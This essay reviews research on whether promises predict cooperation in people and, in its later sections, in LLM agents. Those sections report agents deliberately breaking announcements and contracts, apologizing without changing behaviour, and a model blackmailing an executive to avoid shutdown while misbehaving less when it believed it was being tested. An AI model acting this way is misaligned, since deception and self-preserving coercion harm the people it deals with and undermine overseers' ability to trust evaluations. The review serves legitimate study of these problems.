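People do seem to cooperate more when they can talk to each other. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 experimental results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than 84% of those who could not. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46), where the equivalent figure is 68%. It was also stronger in larger groups. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People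 Keep Their Promises?*, also cites a review by Sally of experiments from 1958 to 1992 as evidence that talk increases cooperation.

Ann can't tell from these averages whether to believe Ben. People who talk may agree on a plan, or come to like each other, without promising anything. To find out how well a promise predicts behavior, researchers have to compare people who made one with people who could have made one and didn't.

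### Promises in a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students in California play a trust game. One student, the truster, could take $5 for each player or trust an anonymous partner. A trusted partner could keep $14 and leave the truster nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the truster $12 unless it came up 1. By rolling, the partner gave up $4 and gave the truster $10 on average. Because of the die, a truster who got nothing couldn't be sure that her partner had cheated.

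In some sessions, the partner could first write the truster a non-binding note. In those sessions, 67% of partners cooperated, compared with 44% in sessions without notes. In another version, in which both players got $7 if the truster declined, 49% cooperated with notes and 25% without.

Across the two versions, 48 of 91 partners used the note to promise cooperation, and 79% of them kept the promise. Of the other 43, 33% cooperated. Trusters could profit from this difference. In the $7 version, trusting a partner was worthwhile only if he was at least 70% likely to cooperate, and 83% of those who made a promise cooperated, compared with 16% of those who did not.

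Partners who planned to keep the $14 had a good reason to promise, because trusters trusted 79% of the partners who promised and 37% of the others. Yet only 10 of the 39 partners who defected had promised. This is easier to explain if many people dislike lying than if people are purely selfish.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repetition of the original study under a double-blind procedure, with statistically indistinguishable results. This suggests that the participants were probably not just worried about what the experimenter would think.

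The effect of messages also lasted at least three weeks. Ederer and Schneider (2018), in *The Persistent Power of Promises*, ran the game with 707 students in Zurich and at Yale, for about three times as much money. Partners chose immediately, within a day of leaving the laboratory, or three weeks later. In all three cases, they cooperated 35% to 38% of the time without messages and 55% to 58% with them. Trusting was worthwhile in this game if the chance of cooperation was above 50%, so messages turned it from a bad bet into a slightly favourable one.

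*Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) repeated the game with 216 participants in the Netherlands and found promises less informative. Among partners whose notes reached the truster, 59% of those who made a promise cooperated, compared with 45% of those who made none. With only 54 such partners, this difference could easily be due to chance.

### When everyone promises

Vanberg had 192 German students chat by computer in pairs. A random draw then decided which student in each pair would choose between keeping €14 and rolling the die. Because neither knew during the chat who would choose, each could hope to receive a promise as well as make one, and 79% of the students' messages contained a promise to roll. Among students who chose for the person they had chatted with, 73% of those who had promised to roll did so, compared with 52% of those who had made no promise.

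In an experiment in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2017), most trusters asked their partners for a promise when they could, and almost all of those partners then made one. Trusters more readily believed promises they had asked for than volunteered ones, although partners were no more likely to keep them.

Asking for a promise may be even less useful when a third party does it. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, studied a television game show that ended in a prisoner's dilemma. Forty percent of players volunteered a promise to cooperate, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who did not. But promises made in response to a direct question from the presenter did not predict whether the player would cooperate.

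Belot and colleagues suggest that people feel less guilty about breaking a promise they were pushed into making. Charness and Dufwenberg propose that such promises don't change anyone's expectations, so breaking them lets nobody down. The explanation may simply be that players who plan to defect promise too, because refusing when asked on television would practically announce their plan.

### Large sums and careful wording

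Someone who keeps a promise when only four dollars is at stake may break one when the stakes are higher. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) examines *Friend or Foe*, a game show with much larger stakes, in which defecting was never worse for a player than cooperating and was sometimes better. Almost half of the contestants cooperated, and the rate was about the same whether the stakes were $200 or more than $10,000. Contestants who could have watched earlier episodes behaved differently from those who could not, apparently because they took account of what they could expect from their opponents.

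The stakes may still matter in other ways. In *A Public Dilemma*, an earlier paper on their show, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006) found that 40% of players cooperated, and that those who had earned more of the prize money cooperated less. A player's promise was a good predictor of his own choice but not of his opponent's, so players seem to have made little use of one of the best clues to what their opponents would do.

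We can't infer from these findings what people would do with $10,000 in private, because contestants know that friends, employers and perhaps millions of strangers will see if they cheat. Contestants are also unusual in having chosen to appear on television.

A contestant who wants to defect without feeling like a liar can avoid making an explicit, unconditional promise. *Malleable Lies* classifies statements on another high-stakes show by whether they are conditional or unconditional, and explicit or implicit. Suppose Ben tells Ann "I'll help if you deserve it" or "I'm not the sort of person who lets people down". If he then refuses to help, he can tell himself that she didn't deserve it, or that he never promised anything. *Malleable Lies* reports that contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

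Ann should therefore pay attention to what Ben avoids promising. But if people learn to distrust vague wording, defectors who are willing to lie outright have a reason to make clear promises. Honest people sometimes have real conditions to attach to a promise, and Ann could easily mistake their caution for evasion.

### Explaining a failure to help

In all these games, people meet once. If they meet repeatedly and something goes wrong, they can also say what they meant to do. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, tested whether such statements are true. In their experiment, 312 students in Nottingham played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. After every round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another with the same partner. Helping took 2 points from the giver and gave the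 receiver 3 or 4, depending on the session.

In half of the sessions, students had to send one of two messages at the same time as they made each choice, stating which action they had chosen. The message could therefore influence only later rounds. It was useful mainly to students whose help had failed to arrive and who wanted to say that they had meant to give it.

Messages matched choices 78% of the time when help was worth 4 points and 68% when it was worth 3. The students were less reliable than these figures suggest, because the figures include everyone who admitted defecting. Hardly anyone who cooperated claimed to have defected, so an admission was almost always true. A claim to have cooperated was true about 67% of the time in the 4-point game and 39% in the 3-point game.

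Excuses were even less reliable. When a student received no help and the partner claimed to have chosen to help, the failure was an accident in only 24% of cases in the 4-point game and 8% in the 3-point game. Students also lied more when they had trust to lose. They admitted about 60% of their defections overall, but only 45% to 48% of their first defections.

Most participants were honest in some rounds and dishonest in others. More than nine in ten lied at least once, but a majority lied in no more than 30% of rounds. Consistent liars were rarer than people who always defected and admitted it, even though lying paid better.

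Messages increased cooperation from 33% to 44% in the 4-point game. In the 3-point game, cooperation was 25% without messages and 21% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the benefit probably explains why the results differed. With 4 points at stake, two players who never forgave could still sustain cooperation, because each had enough to lose. With 3 points, accidents ended cooperation between such players too soon to make it worthwhile, so a selfish player had no reason to mean what he said.

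In the 4-point game, students who said they focused mainly on messages also did better, earning 0.97 points per round compared with 0.88 for those who looked mainly at outcomes. In the 3-point game, the difference was 0.01. Students who always began by cooperating and saying so did well in the 4-point game, averaging 0.99. Liars exploited these students, but the students' greater willingness to forgive meant they gained more than others from partners who had failed by accident. In the 3-point game, the most successful students always began by defecting and claiming to have cooperated.

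Arechar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which players could see each other's true intentions. That information did help at the lower benefit, so messages in the 3-point game seem to have been unhelpful because too many were false.

Talk can also reduce cooperation. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* reports an experiment in which strangers made public statements before repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some forms of communication failed to increase efficient cooperation or reduced it, and cooperation was lower when people could publicly commit to an action.

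### How far a promise should change Ann's mind

The table below compares the studies, using calculations from the published figures where necessary. All the messages were free to send. For the television show, the table assumes that 40% of players cooperated, the rate in the 2006 paper. For the repeated game, a "promise" means a claim to have chosen cooperation.

| Study | Game, speakers and message | Everyone who cooperated | After a promise | Without a promise | Defectors who promised |
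|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Dufwenberg | One-shot trust game, 91 students, handwritten note | 57% | 79% | 33% | 26% |
| Ismayilov and Potters | Same game, 54 participants, delivered note | 54% | 59% | 45% | 56% |
| Vanberg | One-shot choice to share, 192 students, chat with the same partner | 69% | 73% | 52% | 69% |
| Belot and colleagues | Television dilemma, contestants, volunteered promise | 40% | about 70% | about 20% | about 20% |
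| Arechar and colleagues, 4 points | Repeated dilemma, 78 students, choice of two messages | 44% | 67% | about 2% | 39% |
| Arechar and colleagues, 3 points | Repeated dilemma, 80 students, choice of two messages | 21% | 39% | about 2% | 40% |

Promises were followed by more cooperation in every study, but how much Ann could learn from a promise varied. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, a promise should have raised her estimate of the chance of cooperation from 57% to 79%. In Vanberg's, it should have raised it only from 69% to 73%, although his students kept their promises nearly as often.

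The last column explains most of this. A promise is more informative when fewer unreliable people make it. Only a quarter of the defectors promised in California, whereas more than two thirds did in Vanberg's experiment, where promising was normal. His students would have learned more from a missing promise, which should have lowered their estimate from 69% to 52%.

People do not seem to lie whenever it suits them, but at least one promise in five was false in each of these studies. Ann should also look at what Ben would gain by cheating. In the 3-point game, most claims to have cooperated were false.

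### Judging people without a promise

Ann might hope to tell from Ben's manner whether he means what he says. Some observers can make useful predictions. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven asked people to estimate how likely players on the television show were to cooperate, both before and after the players talked. The observers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise.

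That is a modest skill. Someone can expect more of women in general without being able to tell an honest woman from a dishonest one, and can believe volunteered promises without noticing anything about the speaker's face. To show that people can detect cooperators by sight, an experiment would have to compare players of the same sex who had said the same things.

Watching what Ben does in another situation may be more useful. In experiments by Jordan and colleagues and by Gambetta and Przepiorka, how people shared money in one game was a clue to how trustworthy they would be in the next.

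People are far from perfectly consistent, though. Arechar and colleagues studied 312 students, who each played about 13 repeated games, with a new partner each time. In the first round of each game, 40 students always cooperated and 81 always defected. The other 191 (61%) cooperated in some first rounds and defected in others.

The students who always began by defecting were the easiest to predict, since they cooperated in only 3% to 8% of later rounds. Those who always began by cooperating cooperated in 51% to 72% of later rounds, partly because they retaliated against partners who had defected. These results give some support for counting past acts, but they also show how much the models simplify by giving each player a fixed strategy for life.

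Ann may learn little from Ben's promises about how he treats people in general. Vanberg reassigned half of his students to new partners after the chat. When these students chose for someone they had never talked to, 54% cooperated, whether or not they had made their old partner a promise. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, hearing that Ben made Carl a promise should not make Ann expect better treatment herself.

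Indirect reciprocity depends on how people treat third parties, which makes it unclear whom a promise binds. If Ben promises Ann that he will help the next person who asks, the promise might bind him to Ann, to that person, or to neither. Vanberg's experiment doesn't show which, because his students promised only to share with the person they were talking to.

### The promise or the listener's expectation

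Ben may keep his promise because he dislikes breaking his word, or because he knows that Ann is counting on him. Charness and Dufwenberg favoured the second explanation, that people feel guilty about disappointing others. They asked partners to guess how much cooperation trusters expected. In the $5 version with notes, partners who cooperated guessed 73% on average, and those who defected guessed 45%.

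This correlation could also arise because people who have decided to cooperate assume that others expect them to. To separate the two explanations, Vanberg switched some students' partners after they had chatted. Students who then had to make a choice affecting a new partner knew about the switch and could read that person's earlier chat, but the new partner did not know. A new partner who had received a promise from someone else would therefore expect as much as the original partner.

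Students who had made a promise estimated their partner's confidence in them, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.80 if they kept the same partner. The estimate was nearly as high, 0.76, if they were switched to a new partner who had received someone else's promise. But 73% of them cooperated with the old partner and only 54% with the new one. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises, not just about meeting expectations.

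Expectations can still matter. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) studied people who had made a promise and varied what they believed the other person expected. This changed how they behaved. Ederer and Stremitzer propose a model of conditional guilt that also accounts for the earlier findings. Both results would make sense if, for example, people felt guilty only about disappointing hopes they had raised themselves.

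*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier experiments had not varied both the promise and the expectation independently. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) identifies three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that does not depend on what the other person expects. If duty is the main motive, Ann can doubt Ben without making him less reliable. If expectations matter too, she may do better to show him that she trusts him.

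### Whether promising makes people cooperate

Both explanations hold only if promising changes what people do. But cooperative people may just promise more often, in which case promises would predict cooperation without causing it.

Whether promising makes people more cooperative or only identifies those who would have cooperated anyway, Ann can treat a promise Ben volunteers as evidence that he will cooperate. If promising does make people more cooperative, she should also ask everyone for a promise. Otherwise, asking will lead nearly everyone to promise, and she will learn nothing from it.

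Overall rates of cooperation can help show whether notes change behavior or only let cooperative people identify themselves, because sorting people into promisers and others does not change how many of them cooperate. In the two versions run by Charness and Dufwenberg, 34% of partners cooperated without notes and 57% with them, so the notes did more than identify cooperative people. If the notes had no effect on partners who didn't promise, those who did promise would have cooperated about 36% of the time without notes, instead of 79%. Almost the whole gap between the two groups would then be due to what the promisers wrote.

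When trusters wrote the notes, 39% of partners cooperated, no more than without messages, so receiving a note wasn't enough to raise cooperation. But this doesn't show that the promise made the difference. Writing a friendly note may make a partner more willing to help the recipient, whether or not the note contains a promise.

Ismayilov and Potters tried to isolate the effect of making a promise by delivering only half of the notes that partners wrote to trusters. Partners learned whether their note would be delivered before they chose what to do. Among those whose notes were not delivered, 39% of partners who had made a promise cooperated, compared with 11% of those who had not. In 2012 Ismayilov and Potters took this as evidence that people feel bound by a promise that nobody has read.

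In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015), Ismayilov and Potters later added a control treatment in which partners could write notes but not make promises. Cooperation was no lower on average without promises. They now concluded that promises do not make people trustworthy, and that cooperators are just more likely to make them.

Vanberg's results seem to contradict this. Students who had made a promise cooperated more with the person they had promised, but with new partners they were no more cooperative than other students, so they do not look like generally cooperative people.

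The findings can be reconciled if some people come to like a particular person when they talk to her. They would promise to help her because they already wanted to, and they would treat a stranger no better than anyone else does. Forbidding the promise would not change how much they help, but giving them a different partner would. The notes in the Dutch experiment also fit this account. Even among partners who had promised nothing, 45% cooperated if their note arrived and 11% if it didn't, though these groups had only 20 and 18 members.

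On this evidence, letting people talk probably makes them more cooperative, but it is much less certain that the promise itself does. The promises on television were uninformative, which also suggests that saying the words is not enough to make people cooperate.

A better experiment would have each partner write two notes that differed only in whether they contained a promise. He would say which one he preferred to send, and a coin toss would decide which one the truster received. Experimenters could then compare partners who wanted to promise and had their promise sent with those who wanted to promise but had their other note sent. If the first group cooperated more, promising would have caused it, since both groups wanted to promise and both wrote to the truster. Detecting a difference of 14 percentage points, like the one between promisers and others in the Dutch experiment, would take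 about 200 partners in each group.

That would settle how promises affect the people who make them, but not whether Ann can keep believing promises once defectors learn how useful they are. Arechar and colleagues found mildly reassuring evidence that messages and cooperation changed little over a session. But a session lasted about 90 minutes, and partners met for several rounds, so liars risked retaliation. A harder test would have people play for weeks, always with new partners who know nothing about them except what they promise. Promises alone would deserve some trust from strangers if people who made them still cooperated much more often than those who did not. But if defectors came to promise as often as cooperators, the sceptics would be right to ask for more than a promise.

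## Whether AI agents do what they say

Ben might also be an AI agent, a program in which a large language model decides what to do. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some companies let them negotiate and buy things on people's behalf. Such an agent can tell Ann in fluent English what it intends to do. But people seem to keep promises partly because they would feel guilty about breaking them or because they dislike lying, and a language model may have nothing that works the same way.

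Researchers have begun to test this with the kinds of games they give to people.

### Promises assigned by the experimenters

Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, DeepSeek-V3.2, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers told each model the rules of a game and what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would actually do. They used six games with three to five players, went through the possible combinations of announcements, and took each model's most common answer out of five.

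On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these departures would bother no one. In one game, three people fish in a lake and can catch up to five fish each. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model announces that it will catch two and the other players announce four each. If all three keep their word, the total is ten and nobody gets a fish. If the model catches one instead, it gets one fish and the others get four each, so everyone is better off even though the model broke its promise. If it catches none, it saves the lake for the others but gains nothing itself. Catching three, four or five makes no difference, because the lake collapses anyway.

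In the public goods game, breaking a promise does hurt the others. Three players have five tokens each and can put any number into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally, so each token contributed returns half a token to every player. If all three promise five tokens and keep their word, they end up with 7.5 each. If one of them instead secretly keeps all five, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

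On average, models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without lowering the group's score, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The lower rate suggests some restraint, though models varied widely in the second case. In the public goods game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model broke every promise to contribute. The smaller Qwen3 model always contributed exactly what it had announced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its promise in somewhat under half of the scenarios.

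GPT-5 broke its promise 83% of the time, which is the rate expected of a player who always contributes nothing. There are six possible announcements, from zero to five tokens, and such a player keeps its word only in the one case in six where it has announced zero. GPT-5 may therefore have ignored the announcement.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In about half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the promise, with a share of 83% for GPT-5-mini but only 19% for the larger Qwen3 model. Some models did consider their promise and set it aside. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, then caught five and noted that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules". However, a model's written reasoning can leave things out, and some companies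 filter it before anyone else sees it.

### What an assigned promise can show

This experiment has two important limits for Ann. First, the models did not choose their announcements. An assigned promise is not evidence about the model, so the experiment cannot show whether Ann should believe a promise that an agent volunteers.

The experiments on people could not settle whether making a promise changes what someone does, because people chose for themselves whether to promise. Here the experimenters chose the models' announcements, so if a model acts differently after different announcements, the announcements must have caused the difference. In the public goods game, the announcements had no effect on GPT-5 and completely determined what the smaller Qwen3 model did.

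Shi and colleagues argue that models that break promises assigned to them would probably break their own as well. That doesn't follow for people, since students in Vanberg's experiment were more likely to cooperate with a partner they had made a promise to than with one who had received someone else's promise. A model might also treat its own promises differently from assigned ones.

The second limit is the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. The rules of every game ended with an instruction to maximize the final payout. An agent that follows this instruction has to break its promise whenever that would increase its payout. Students in the experiments on promises could also earn more by cheating, but they were free to weigh the money against their conscience. The 56.6% therefore partly measures how well the models followed instructions.

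### Promises the agents made themselves

A second study by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed the first limit but kept the second. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five, for ten rounds. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, and each chose an action after seeing them all. Afterwards they learned what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw their own ratings again when they planned the next round.

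The table shows how often agents went against their own announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets are the share of these cases that the agent had planned before making its announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (sharing a bill tempts people to order expensive food) | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
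| El Farol bar (going out is fun only if fewer than half go) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Fishing | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one person must give something up or all suffer) | 29% (4.5%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

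Across all 18 combinations, agents broke 49% of their announcements. In 79% of those cases, they had planned to do so rather than changing their minds later. But the private planning stage may have encouraged these lies, because agents had to state separately what they would do and what they would say, which suggests that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues also warn that a model's written plan may not reflect the process that produces its choice.

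Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude kept every promise in the weakest-link game and broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama was the most reliable of the three in the fishing game and the least reliable in every other game. Ann therefore learns little from knowing which model an agent runs on unless she also knows how that model behaves in her situation.

Broken promises did not always signal bad intentions either. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But if only one person orders the expensive dish, that person gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8 each.

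GPT agents nearly always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so they got 2 each. Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and got almost 3 each. In the bar game, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go out and then stayed home. Judged only by kept promises, Llama was as unreliable as GPT at dinner, though its agents' orders left the group better off.

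### Whether the agents learned

Some agents became more truthful as the rounds went on. Every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30% after that. In the public goods game, GPT's rate of broken promises fell from 97% to 5%, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%.

This mostly made the agents more honest about their selfishness. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2 each, but now they usually said so in advance. GPT agents in the public goods game ended up earning 5.03 each, compared with the 5 they would have earned if nobody contributed. Only Claude's groups in that game became noticeably more cooperative, with earnings rising from 5 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.5.

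Trust ratings followed the agents' honesty rather than their generosity. When one Claude agent dined with four GPT agents, nearly all of them lied in the first round. By the fourth, they all truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish, and their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, although they treated each other no better than before. These agents would look excellent in a register of kept promises but would still refuse to help Ann, so the register would be useful to her only if it also showed what each agent had promised.

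Other agents never improved. In all-GPT groups, diners kept announcing the cheap dish for ten rounds, even though they rated one another barely above 1 out of 5. This is close to Farrell and Rabin's babbling equilibrium. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT agents broke 10% of their promises in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on.

### Who loses when models meet

Most of the groups described so far contained copies of one model, but an agent in a market will meet other models. When one Llama agent dined with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments and adjusted to them, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as cheap talk. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after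 hearing all the others.

This account is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain one result. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. Two Llamas among three Claude agents again did much worse than the Claude agents. If Llama were simply too trusting, adding a second Llama should not have reversed the result with GPT. Nobody could have predicted this reversal by testing each model with copies of itself.

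The losses also depended on the game. In the diner's dilemma, an agent that orders the cheap dish helps pay for everyone else's dinner. In the weakest-link game, trusting agents lost little compared with the other players, because low effort by one player reduces everyone's payoff.

### When talk makes agents steadier

A study of smaller models seems more favourable to cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two other games for ten rounds. Each pair ran on one of four downloadable models: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 or Gemma 2. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

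Much of this improvement came from agents no longer switching between their two options every round. Without messages, more than 90% of Qwen agents and most Granite agents did this, even in games where one option was always better. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. In a few combinations of model, game and story, messages made play less steady.

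An agent can play steadily without keeping its word. For example, an agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would be perfectly steady. Lorè and colleagues did not measure how often agents did what they said in their messages, so their result does not conflict with the two studies by Shi and colleagues.

It does show that talk can help agents. Depending on the game, both players chose the cooperative option 26 to 30 percentage points more often when they exchanged messages, and payoffs rose in all four games. The messages may have helped partly by conveying intentions. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with different text, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by about 13 points, compared with 7 for irrelevant text. In Falcon, however, irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message, so having something to read before choosing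 seems to have mattered more than what the partner said.

### Breaking contracts

Unlike a one-sentence announcement, a business agreement spells out what each side must do and when. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as parties to a catering contract, with no court or arbitrator to punish a breach. Over 11 weeks, the customer paid one week and the supplier delivered the next. The model played one side, and in the main comparison the other side was a program that did its part until it saw a breach and then stopped.

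As the supplier, Claude broke the contract without provocation in 42% of games, GPT in 29% and Gemini in 16%. A program that tried to comply broke it in only 3% of games, so bad luck, such as food spoiling or ingredients failing to arrive, probably explains only some of these breaches. As the customer, GPT broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods.

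The timing makes sense because the customer has nothing more to gain from the supplier once the last delivery has arrived, so a purely selfish customer will not pay. GPT's breaches raised its payoff by only about 6% compared with a customer that tried to comply.

GPT's conduct also shows that a record can depend heavily on whether it counts individual turns or whole contracts. As a customer, GPT did what the contract required in 83% of its turns before the other side had breached, so Ann would think it fairly reliable if she looked at turns. If she looked at whole contracts, she would find that it kept its word in a tenth of them.

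Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help read the agents' reasoning, and classified 93.6% of customer breaches and 55.6% of supplier breaches as deliberate, though they describe this analysis as preliminary. In one case, Claude delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then chose to breach because that was cheaper. Agents broke contracts they could almost certainly have fulfilled about as often as contracts that were hard to fulfil, so difficulty does not explain the breaches.

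The agents were much less willing to let others cheat them. When the other side defected from the start, they stopped cooperating in at least nine cases out of ten. Some were slow to react, and as a supplier Claude lost about 20 on average before it stopped cooperating.

These breaches occurred when agents were told simply to maximize their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to breach first, or told them that the parties would deal with each other repeatedly, unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned less, and suppliers earned much less than the program that tried to comply. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave these instructions out. Ann usually won't see the instructions Ben's owner gave it, and they may matter more than the model Ben runs on.

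### Saying sorry

An agent that cheats Ann may apologize to her. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested what Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 do after apologizing. They told two copies of a model that a round of the prisoner's dilemma had just ended, for example with one of them defecting and the other cooperating. Each copy decided whether to apologize, and if so wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. Each then saw the other's decision and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

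The apologies did not reliably predict what the agents did next. Mistral apologized after its partner had exploited it, though it had done nothing wrong, but it kept defecting even when its partner cooperated. Claude apologized even after both sides had cooperated. Ann learns nothing from an apology if the agent apologizes whatever has happened.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also offer compensation by taking over part of its partner's penalty. After one side had defected, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but not when they came from Claude or Mistral. This only partly supports the view that Ann should trust costly signals.

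The theory of costly signals gives little reason to expect compensation to work here. Under the standard penalties in this experiment, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator loses nothing. If an apology persuades the other player to cooperate for one more round, an agent that then cooperates loses 2 instead of 6, saving 4, while an agent that defects loses nothing, saving 6. So if a sincere apologizer gains by paying compensation, an insincere one does too. As with Ben and Dora, a costly apology can separate the two only if they expect enough further rounds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini may have cooperated because people usually do so after making amends in the models' training texts, but the experiment does not test this.

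The compensation was also a smaller sacrifice than it looks. The agents saw the adjusted penalties, but the experiment ended after the next choice and nothing later depended on those penalties.

### Why the results differ

The five studies measured different things under different conditions:

| Study | Who chose the promise or message | Could the other side react later? | What the researchers measured | Result |
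|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | Experimenters | No | Actions that differed from the announcement | 57% on average |
| *When Agents Lie* | The agent | Yes, over ten rounds | Actions that differed from the announcement | 0% to 99%, depending on model and game |
| Lorè and colleagues | The agent | Yes, over ten rounds | Changes of action between rounds | 64% without messages, 19% with them |
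| Sajja and colleagues | Experimenters, who supplied the contracts | Yes, until the contract ended | Contracts broken without provocation | 16% to 90%, depending on model and role |
| Ufeoshi and colleagues | The agent | Only in the next choice | Cooperation after an apology | Varied by model |

The evidence is strongest that the game and the prompt affect whether agents do what they say, because researchers varied these while keeping the model the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfectly honest in one game but broke most of its promises in another. Changing a few lines of the prompt prevented most of the breaches of contract.

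It is less clear whether agents treat their own promises differently from assigned ones. They broke 49% of their own announcements and 57% of assigned ones, but the two studies used different models, and only one allowed the agents to learn. A fairer test would copy Vanberg's design. After an agent made a promise, the experimenters would, in some trials, replace it with a second copy of the same model, which would know that someone else had made the promise. If the original agents kept their promises more often than the replacements did, having made the promise would matter in itself.

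Memory probably matters too, but it doesn't always help. In repeated games, some agents stopped lying once their partners had seen the results, while GPT agents in the diner's dilemma kept lying. Telling agents about future dealings reduced breaches, as the theory of reciprocity predicts. But an agent can respond to this incentive only if its prompt or memory includes the relevant history. Unlike a human cheat, an agent that starts each conversation afresh may have no record of having made a promise.

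Most of the models in these experiments now have successors, including all three in the contracting study. By October 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and Google had released Gemini 3.8 Flash. The percentages may not apply to these newer models. The five studies also don't show whether models are becoming more or less honest, because no two of them gave the same test to an older and a newer model from the same company.

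### Whether conduct in a test predicts conduct outside it

Ben may act differently when Ann meets him outside the laboratory. In both studies by Shi and colleagues, the prompt described the model as an agent in a strategic game. People don't usually think of bluffing at poker as lying, and a model trained on their writing might have learned the same distinction. If so, it might keep its word more often in real dealings than in these games. Sajja and colleagues found frequent breaches in simulations of catering, hotel cleaning and computer hosting, which suggests that a more businesslike setting is not enough to make agents honest, although these results may not carry over to real dealings either.

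More worryingly, an agent may behave well because it thinks someone is checking. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. The researchers also asked it to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested.

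A difference this large can make test results misleading. Suppose a model recognizes four out of five tests and misbehaves at these rates. Researchers will see it misbehave in about 16% of tests, although it misbehaves 55% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it gets better at recognizing tests, its results will improve even if its conduct elsewhere stays the same.

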